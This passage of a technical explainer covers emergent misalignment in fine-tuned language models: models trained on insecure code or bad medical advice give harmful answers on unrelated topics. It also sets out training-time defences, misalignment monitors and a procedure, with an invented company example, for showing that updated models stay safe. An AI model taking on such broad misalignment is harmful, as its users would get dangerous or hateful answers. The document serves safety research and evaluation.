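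Ruscio and colleagues then continued training for 32 steps after deleting the stored average. For Pythia, this lowered the final loss on sentiment by 0.127 nats compared with normal training. But when they compared the two versions at equal loss on the news task, deletion lowered the sentiment loss by only 0.026 nats at one level and raised it by 0.004 nats at another. Most of the apparent protection came from a difference in how far the two versions had learned the new task.

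## When the smallest change in weights is a broad change in behaviour

Anchoring limits how far the weights move, in the hope that the model's behaviour will also change less. This can fail in emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also behaves badly on questions unrelated to the training data.

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after training models on ordinary coding requests paired with code that contained hidden security flaws. When they asked these models open-ended questions unrelated to code, some answers suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the original rates of misaligned responses at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for an open model with 32 billion parameters. Researchers usually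 have another model score the responses. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence.

Catastrophic forgetting does not fully explain why fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt measured how fine-tuning shifted the internal activations of a 32-billion-parameter chat model. Secure and insecure training code shifted the activations in much the same direction, toward those of the model before its alignment training. Only LoRA training on insecure code also shifted them toward the pattern typical of misaligned responses, and only that model became broadly misaligned.

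### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. In an early round of experiments, they trained a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones.

They wanted to compare it with a model that gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally, but such a model was hard to produce. When they mixed in good advice from other fields, the model was still broadly misaligned, even when only a sixth of the data was bad. With twelve good examples for each bad one, the misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

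A KL penalty worked better. It penalised divergence between the new and original models' outputs on questions from other fields, while training on the medical data went on as usual. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

They trained narrow and broad versions in three ways: with a rank-1 LoRA, a rank-32 LoRA, and a steering vector, which is a learned list of numbers added to one layer's activations. They then compared the two versions on three measures.

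- **Size.** They scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the training loss. The broad change typically reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm, and that loss was lower than the narrow change could reach at any size.
- **Robustness.** They replaced part of each learned change $x$ with noise $y$ at right angles to it, using $x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$. At every noise level, the narrow version's loss rose more.
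- **Stability.** They removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training. With both the steering vector and LoRA, the model became broadly misaligned.

The broad version also had about twice the KL divergence from the original model, on both medical and general questions. So in these experiments, the smaller weight change tended to alter behaviour more.

Behaving badly everywhere fits medical data better than behaving badly only in medicine, possibly because a narrow model first has to classify a question as medical. If it assigns only 95% probability to a question about jaw pain being medical, and splits its probability between bad and good answers accordingly, it incurs an extra loss of about $-\ln 0.95=0.05$ nats. A model that always answers badly avoids this extra loss. The experiments above do not test this hypothesis directly.

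In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule to look for a better-aligned solution. They found none with meaningfully better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

### What this implies for an anchor

Let $L_b$ and $\delta_b$ be the training loss and weight change of the broad solution, and $L_n$ and $\delta_n$ those of the narrow one. If $L_b<L_n$ and $\|\delta_b\|<\|\delta_n\|$, then for every $\lambda\ge0$

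$$L_b+\frac\lambda2\|\delta_b\|^2<L_n+\frac\lambda2\|\delta_n\|^2 .$$

No strength of L2-SP would lead training to that narrow solution rather than the broad one. A very large $\lambda$ would prevent both solutions, but only by keeping the model from learning the task. This inference from the measurements of Soligo and colleagues assumes that the same ordering of loss and distance holds in the anchored run.

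A toy case shows where the difference in distance could come from. Suppose a model answers questions on 100 subjects, ten of them medical. Its tendency to answer badly on subject $i$ is

$$z_i=s+a_i ,$$

where $s$ is a shared "tone" parameter and $a_i$ affects only subject $i$. All the parameters start at zero, and the training data ask for $z_i=1$ on the ten medical subjects. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

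Changing only the ten medical parameters moves the weights a distance of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, while changing only the tone moves them a distance of 1 but affects all 100 subjects.

| Solution | Tone $s$ | Each medical $a_i$ | Distance | Change in medical subjects | Change in the other 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical parameters only | 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Tone only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
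| Gradient descent, no anchor | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.91 |
| L2-SP, $\lambda=10$ | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| EWC, full coverage, very small $\lambda$ | 0.09 | 0.91 | 2.88 | 1 | 0.09 |

Gradient descent changes the tone most even without an anchor. If the remaining error on each medical subject is $r$, each step moves $s$ in proportion to $10r$ and each $a_i$ in proportion to $r$, so $s$ moves ten times as far. With L2-SP, training settles where $\lambda s=10r$ and $\lambda a_i=r$, so again $s=10a_i$. The other subjects therefore change 10/11, or 91%, as much as the medical ones at every anchor strength, and a stronger anchor only makes all the changes smaller.

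A hard limit on distance from the pretrained weights is no better at keeping the change narrow. With a radius of 1, the model can learn the medical task completely by changing its tone, but it can't reach the solution that changes only medical answers.

EWC does much better here if its importance weights come from examples covering all 100 subjects equally. The tone affects every example, while each $a_i$ affects one in a hundred, so the tone's importance is 100 times that of each $a_i$. If the examples cover only the ten medical subjects, the ratio is 10, and the other subjects change by 0.5.

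If a developer removed an output penalty like the one Soligo and colleagues used, a model at the narrow solution in the toy case would stay there without an anchor, because that solution already fits the data perfectly. With L2-SP, training would move the model back to the broad solution, which is closer to the reference weights. In the real experiment, the broad solution has a lower loss, which can explain the model's return to it without any anchor.

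In real models, fine-tuning doesn't change behaviour equally on all subjects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the original model's activations on 822 test prompts with its average activations on the training prompts. The farther a prompt was from that average, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be (average rank correlation −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset). They also found that the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical and financial advice, but nearly unrelated after training on medical advice and insecure code. A more realistic toy case would therefore have several tone parameters, each affecting some subjects more than others.

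#### Shared parameters in a controller

Controllers share parameters too. A drone that estimates its mass while hovering uses the same estimate when it climbs. This is desirable because the mass is the same in both manoeuvres, and because the adaptive law can correct the estimate if it is wrong, whereas fine-tuning on fixed data lacks that feedback.

If a controller's output is linear in its parameters and its signals are bounded, a small parameter change can't produce a large output change. The toy model is also linear, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a weight change of size $R$ changes the answer for each subject by at most $\sqrt2R$. This limit is 1.35 for the unanchored solution, and the changes for all 100 subjects are within it. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so it doesn't restrict how many answers change. For a deep network, the corresponding limit on even a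 single answer is usually too loose to be useful.

### Testing the prediction with L2-SP

Drake and Eberstadt applied L2-SP while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on insecure code. They wanted to find out whether the size of the weight change explained why full fine-tuning on these data, unlike LoRA, did not cause broad misalignment.

| $\lambda$ | Broadly misaligned responses |
|---|---|
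| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% |

The figures rise as predicted, but only from one response to nine out of 800 per setting. Full fine-tuning on good medical advice gave 1.00%, so even the highest figure is close to the background level. The anchor clearly affected the training, since the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero and the share of coherent responses rose from 59% to 99%. This rise in coherence also means that more responses can be counted as misaligned.

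This is weak evidence about the prediction. The strongest anchor stopped the model from learning the insecure-code task, so neither solution could appear. Drake and Eberstadt also did only one training run per setting, and they acknowledge that the experiment could show only whether the anchor created broad misalignment, because there was almost none to preserve. The unanchored run does show that the broad solution is not always the default. A better test would fine-tune on bad medical advice, where full fine-tuning gave a misalignment rate of about 22%, and compare anchor strengths at equal rates of bad medical answers.

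The size of a weight change also seems to be a poor warning sign of misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that predict misalignment from measurements taken during LoRA training. The main monitor followed the model's activations along seven directions, such as harmlessness and power-seeking. On three new datasets, it scored 0.989 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It outperformed simpler monitors, including ones based on the size of the weight change. In two runs of the same LLaMA model, activations moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but the misalignment rates were 4.0% and 29.2%.

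### Does limited capacity cause the effect?

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (FAR.AI, 2025) proposed that LoRA's low rank might cause the broad misalignment. If a model had too little freedom to learn a new coding habit, training might instead strengthen a malicious character that the model had learned in pretraining. The paper predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because the model would learn almost nothing at very low ranks, and training at very high ranks would behave like full fine-tuning.

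Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was trained on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased, while average misalignment peaked near rank 50 and then declined. Misalignment rates were only around 2%, and two of the test questions accounted for most of the effect. Other questions showed different patterns. The runs above rank 192 also used 4-bit weights to save memory, so they differed from the others in more than rank.

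Statistically significant misalignment remained at high LoRA ranks. The FAR.AI researchers point out that this should not happen if restricted capacity is the only cause of misalignment and high-rank LoRA is nearly unrestricted.

Drake and Eberstadt found a different pattern in the general-purpose version of the model. Broad misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. This supports the idea that capacity matters, but models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also caused broad misalignment in more than a fifth of responses, so more capacity doesn't reliably prevent the effect.

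These results also don't show what a distance limit would do, since rank does not limit distance.

### Defences during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five kinds of defence:

- A **KL penalty** discourages changes in the model's outputs on the fine-tuning data.
- **LDIFS** penalises the squared distance between the new and original models' activations.
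- **Persona steering** adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, so that the weights have less reason to supply that direction themselves.
- **Inoculation prompting** tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant.
- **Interleaving** mixes ordinary, harmless examples into the fine-tuning data. An improved version selects examples that misaligned models find much harder to predict than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

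None of them penalises distance in the weights. The training configuration includes weight decay of 0.01 on the LoRA factors, but with a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and about 340 steps, decoupled decay would shrink the factors by at most 0.03%, which is too little to anchor the weights.

Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The first two columns of figures average their results over these four datasets. A high rate in the second column means the model learned the narrow task. The last two columns show accuracy on harmless tasks: arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × have swapped meanings, averaged over three versions, and questions in Faroese.

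| Defence | Broad misalignment | Misalignment in the trained field | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% |
| Interleaving, 5% random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
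| Interleaving, 5% selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

Interleaving selected examples worked best, nearly eliminating broad misalignment without reducing what the model learned. Most of these scores come from single runs, so the small differences between methods mean little.

The KL penalty almost completely prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, because that task requires outputs very different from the original model's. The right penalty strength also depended on the data. A coefficient of 0.03 reduced broad misalignment after code training from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the narrow behaviour nearly intact. After training on legal advice, the same coefficient reduced broad misalignment only from 25.3% to 18.4%.

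On average, the KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by 92% and narrow misalignment by 46%. In the toy case, penalising changes on the medical subjects would reduce both by the same proportion. The cut-off for counting a response as misaligned may explain part of the difference, since a modest improvement can move many borderline responses across it. A moderate anchor could therefore reduce measured broad misalignment more than the toy case suggests.

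LDIFS had almost no effect on either broad or narrow misalignment, even when Kaczér and colleagues increased its coefficient from 0.01 to 1. The penalty was probably too weak at every setting they tried, so we can infer little from the result about what a stronger limit on activations could do.

The results for persona steering fit the toy case better. If steering adds 1 to every subject's score during training, the medical subjects already reach their target, so the parameters stay the same and the model learns neither the broad change nor the narrow one. The method also interfered with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, while training with strong persona steering lowered it to 38%.

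Steering in the opposite direction can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, broad misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size did not increase it. In the toy case, subtracting 1 from every score during training doubles the gap the parameters have to close, so the tone ends at 1.82 instead of 0.91.

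Some defences may only hide or delay broad misalignment. In experiments by Soligo and colleagues, models trained with too weak a KL penalty sometimes showed no measured misalignment, but scaling up the learned weight change revealed it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises changes in selected internal features. The method worked well for one pass through the data, but broad misalignment eventually returned with further training, even though the penalty was still active.

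## Writing and judging a claim that an updated model stays within limits

A team that updates a deployed model every month may want to assure a customer or a regulator that the updates "stay within limits". The phrase can refer to the model's weights, its outputs on certain inputs, or its safety, and each meaning requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can still go wrong |
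|---|---|---|
| The weights moved at most $r$ | A measurement on the released file, or a proof that covers the training script | Any change in behaviour that is possible within $r$ |
| Outputs on these inputs changed at most this much | Both models' outputs on a stated set of inputs, with the distance measure and its direction | Changes on other inputs, or large changes on a few inputs if the figure is an average |
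| The behaviour stays safe | Tests of the updated model on requests like those it will receive, with a definition of failure | Failures on requests unlike the tests |

The safety claim also depends on the starting model. If that model already answered malware requests, the updated model can keep answering them and still stay within any limit on changes to its weights and outputs.

### A procedure for repeated updates

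1. **Fix and store the reference.** Choose a version whose behaviour someone has tested. Store its weights and everything else that affects its outputs, including the system prompt, sampling settings and filters. A new system prompt can change refusals while the weights stay identical.

2. **Choose the penalty to suit the claim.** Projection gives a hard limit on distance. If the team has examples of the behaviour it wants to keep, it should also replay them or penalise changes in the outputs, which preserved refusals better than EWC did in the experiments on LLaMA2-7B.

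3. **Log the distance in each layer, using the file that users will get.** Training often keeps a high-precision copy of the weights, which the team rounds for release. For 7 billion weights of about 0.02, rounding to bfloat16 alone moves the model by about 3 in total.

4. **Measure the output distance on a fixed set of inputs.** The set should include behaviour that the update should not touch, and the team should report each type of input separately, with the largest changes as well as the average. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, had no examples of unfamiliar inputs on which to compare their image models, so they made some by randomly distorting training images. Paraphrases and translations could serve a similar purpose for a language model.

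5. **Test the behaviour directly, on prompts that played no part in training or in choosing between versions.** Bühler, Purucker and Hutter (2026), in *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models*, stopped training according to scores on at most 200 validation examples. Those scores were often a poor guide to performance on the test data. Their models handle tables rather than text, but a language-model team that keeps adjusting its training until a small test set looks good runs the same risk.

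6. **Set the thresholds for release and rollback before training starts.** Otherwise the team will be tempted to choose thresholds that the new model happens to meet.

7. **Repeat every measurement against the original reference.** Small updates accumulate, and output divergence can accumulate faster than distance. For small changes, divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so twelve equal updates in the same direction can produce about 144 times the divergence of one.

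### How much a test without failures proves

If a model fails on a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ independent tests show no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure would raise this upper bound to 0.16%, and nine would raise it to 0.52%.

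This limit applies only to requests drawn the same way as the tests. It offers little reassurance about attackers, who search for prompts that cause failures. It also allows up to 1,000 failures in a million harmful requests. If an automated judge misses one failure in five, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 requests, each paraphrased ten times, they may count as only 300 tests, and the limit is then about 1%.

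Repeated testing also weakens the result. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a team trains five such models and tests each on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The team should keep a record of the models that failed. To have 95% confidence in all twelve monthly limits at once, it would need about 5,500 tests a month with no failures.

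### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a chat model that answers tax questions. The model has 7 billion weights in 36 layers, and the company approved its current reference version in January. Every month, the company trains the model on new tax questions. Projection keeps each layer's weights within a Euclidean distance of 5 from their January values, so the whole model stays within $5\sqrt{36}=30$. The company chose this radius after pilot runs, and no theorem links it to safe behaviour.

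In June the company trains a candidate and compares it with the January model. The candidate fails, so the company trains a second one.

| Measurement | Limit for release | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 30 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Largest distance in one layer | 5 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Divergence per answer, unrelated questions | 0.05 nats | 0.02 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Divergence per answer, harmful requests | 0.05 nats | 0.20 nats | 0.03 nats |
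| Harmful requests answered, out of 3,000 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Rise in needless refusals, upper limit at 95% confidence | 2 points | 0.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Tax questions answered correctly | At least 80% | 84% | 82% |

The first candidate uses less than half of the permitted distance and does best on tax questions. On harmful requests, its divergence is only 0.001 nats per token, but the answers average 200 tokens, so the divergence is 0.2 nats per answer. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the probability of any event changes by at most 32 percentage points. A behaviour that the January model never showed could appear in 18% of answers.

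The same candidate diverges from the May version by 0.04 nats per answer on harmful requests, which is within the limit. A team that looked only at the change since the previous month would have missed the warning.

For the second candidate, the company adds stored refusals to the training data. It then tests the model on 3,000 newly drawn harmful requests. This candidate moves farther from the January weights than the first did, yet it answers none of the requests.

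The company also checks that the model has not simply become more reluctant to answer. It sends the January model and the second candidate 1,000 safe requests that look harmful. The January model refuses 40. The second candidate answers 6 of those 40 but refuses 15 others, for a total of 49, a rise of 0.9 percentage points. The standard error depends on the 21 requests where the models differ, and is about $\sqrt{21}/1{,}000$, or 0.46 points. The upper limit at 95% confidence is $0.9+1.645\times0.46\approx1.7$ points.

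After release, reviewers check 1,000 harmful requests from real users each week. The company returns to an earlier version if the model answers five or more of them. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, this rule causes a needless rollback in about 0.4% of weeks. If the true rate is 1%, the rule has a 97% chance of triggering a rollback within a week. The earlier version must have passed every comparison with January, and the company should rehearse the switch.

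### A faulty argument and its repair

Before running any tests on the June model, the company might have been tempted to write:

> Projection keeps the June model within 30 of the January weights. This is less than 2% of the size of those weights, so the two models behave almost identically. The January model refused all 3,000 harmful requests in our test. The June model is therefore safe.

The limit on distance is correct, and so is the percentage, if a typical weight is about 0.02. The mistake is to infer similar behaviour from a small relative distance. The general theorems are too loose to support that inference for a deep network, and there is experimental evidence against it. Yuan and colleagues shifted image-text models in ten random directions, each time by 2% of the size of the weights. Shifts chosen in weight space did not always preserve the models' performance on unfamiliar images.

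The argument then relies on January's test results as evidence about a different model. The first June candidate meets all the argument's conditions but still answers nine harmful requests.

A sound version makes a narrower claim about the second candidate:

> The released weights are at a distance of 16.0 from the January weights. On our stored harmful requests, the divergence from the January model is 0.03 nats per answer, averaged over the January model's answers. The June model answered none of 3,000 newly drawn harmful requests. If our judge catches every failure, the failure rate on requests drawn this way is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. An earlier candidate failed the same kind of test.

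The limit on failures is now based on tests of the model that the company will release, so removing the sentence about distance would not weaken it.

If the team trains only a final linear layer whose inputs have a proven size limit, a weight radius also limits how much the output scores can change. The team still has to show that the permitted change is harmless.

### Warning signs

If tests show that a model's refusals changed after a small weight update, the release should stop, even if the weights stayed within the permitted distance. The update may have moved the weights in a direction that refusals are sensitive to, or someone may have changed the system prompt or a filter.

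Checking each layer's distance is also useful, because a large change in a few layers may not be apparent from the total. In the first June candidate, three layers moved by 4.8 each and the other 33 by 2.0 each. Those three layers account for 34% of the squared distance. They may have caused the failures, which the company can check by restoring their January weights and repeating the tests.

A weaker anchor can improve task results by allowing changes that a stronger one would have prevented. Suppose the July model answers 3% more tax questions correctly, but the team has also cut $\lambda$ to a tenth of its June value. The weaker anchor may explain the gain, so the team should report $\lambda$ with the task score and train a comparison model on the July data with June's $\lambda$. For decoupled decay, the team should also report the product of $\lambda$, the learning rate and the number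 of steps, since the anchor has little effect when this product is far below 1.

An updated model can also pass a test when its change is just below the threshold for failure. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, scaling up the learned weight change sometimes revealed misalignment that ordinary tests had missed. A team can scale up its own update in the same way before release.

### The FDA's scheme for planned changes

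US medical-device regulation has a scheme for similar claims. A manufacturer that retrains the AI model in an authorised device normally has to apply again for each significant change. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the planned changes in advance, and the manufacturer can make them without a new application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of such a plan: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version, from August 2025, keeps all three.

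The scheme's limits apply to the model's performance, not its parameters. In the 2024 text, the FDA asks which parts of the model the manufacturer will change and gives "only a certain set of coefficients" as one possibility, but it recommends no limit on how far those coefficients may move. For devices that update themselves automatically, which are the closest to adaptive controllers, it suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" but doesn't specify what these should limit. A manufacturer could propose a weight radius, but would still have to meet the performance criteria.

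One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the *original* device's sensitivity. The FDA doesn't specify the numbers. If the original detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is 2 points, every later version must detect at least 93%. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, twelve updates could lower sensitivity to 71%.

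The FDA asks manufacturers to test a new version against both the original device and the last modified version, check specifications that the change might affect unintentionally, and keep test data separate from development. If a new version fails the criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and leave the change out. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, which restricts retesting until something passes.

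US law also controls when the reference version can change. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device. A plan doesn't cover every improvement. In another version of the alarm example, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the software can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

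International regulators have adopted similar principles. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its final document on such plans on 6 August 2026. The document limits planned changes to those within the software's original intended use and stresses version control, so that regulators can tell which version they authorised.

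That restriction makes performance limits easier to write for a medical device than for a general chat model. An alarm has a narrow purpose, and its sensitivity and false-alarm rate cover much of what matters. A chat model can write code, give medical advice and respond to requests its developers never considered. A team can use the FDA's approach for each behaviour it names and tests, but passing those tests doesn't support any claim about the model's other behaviours.
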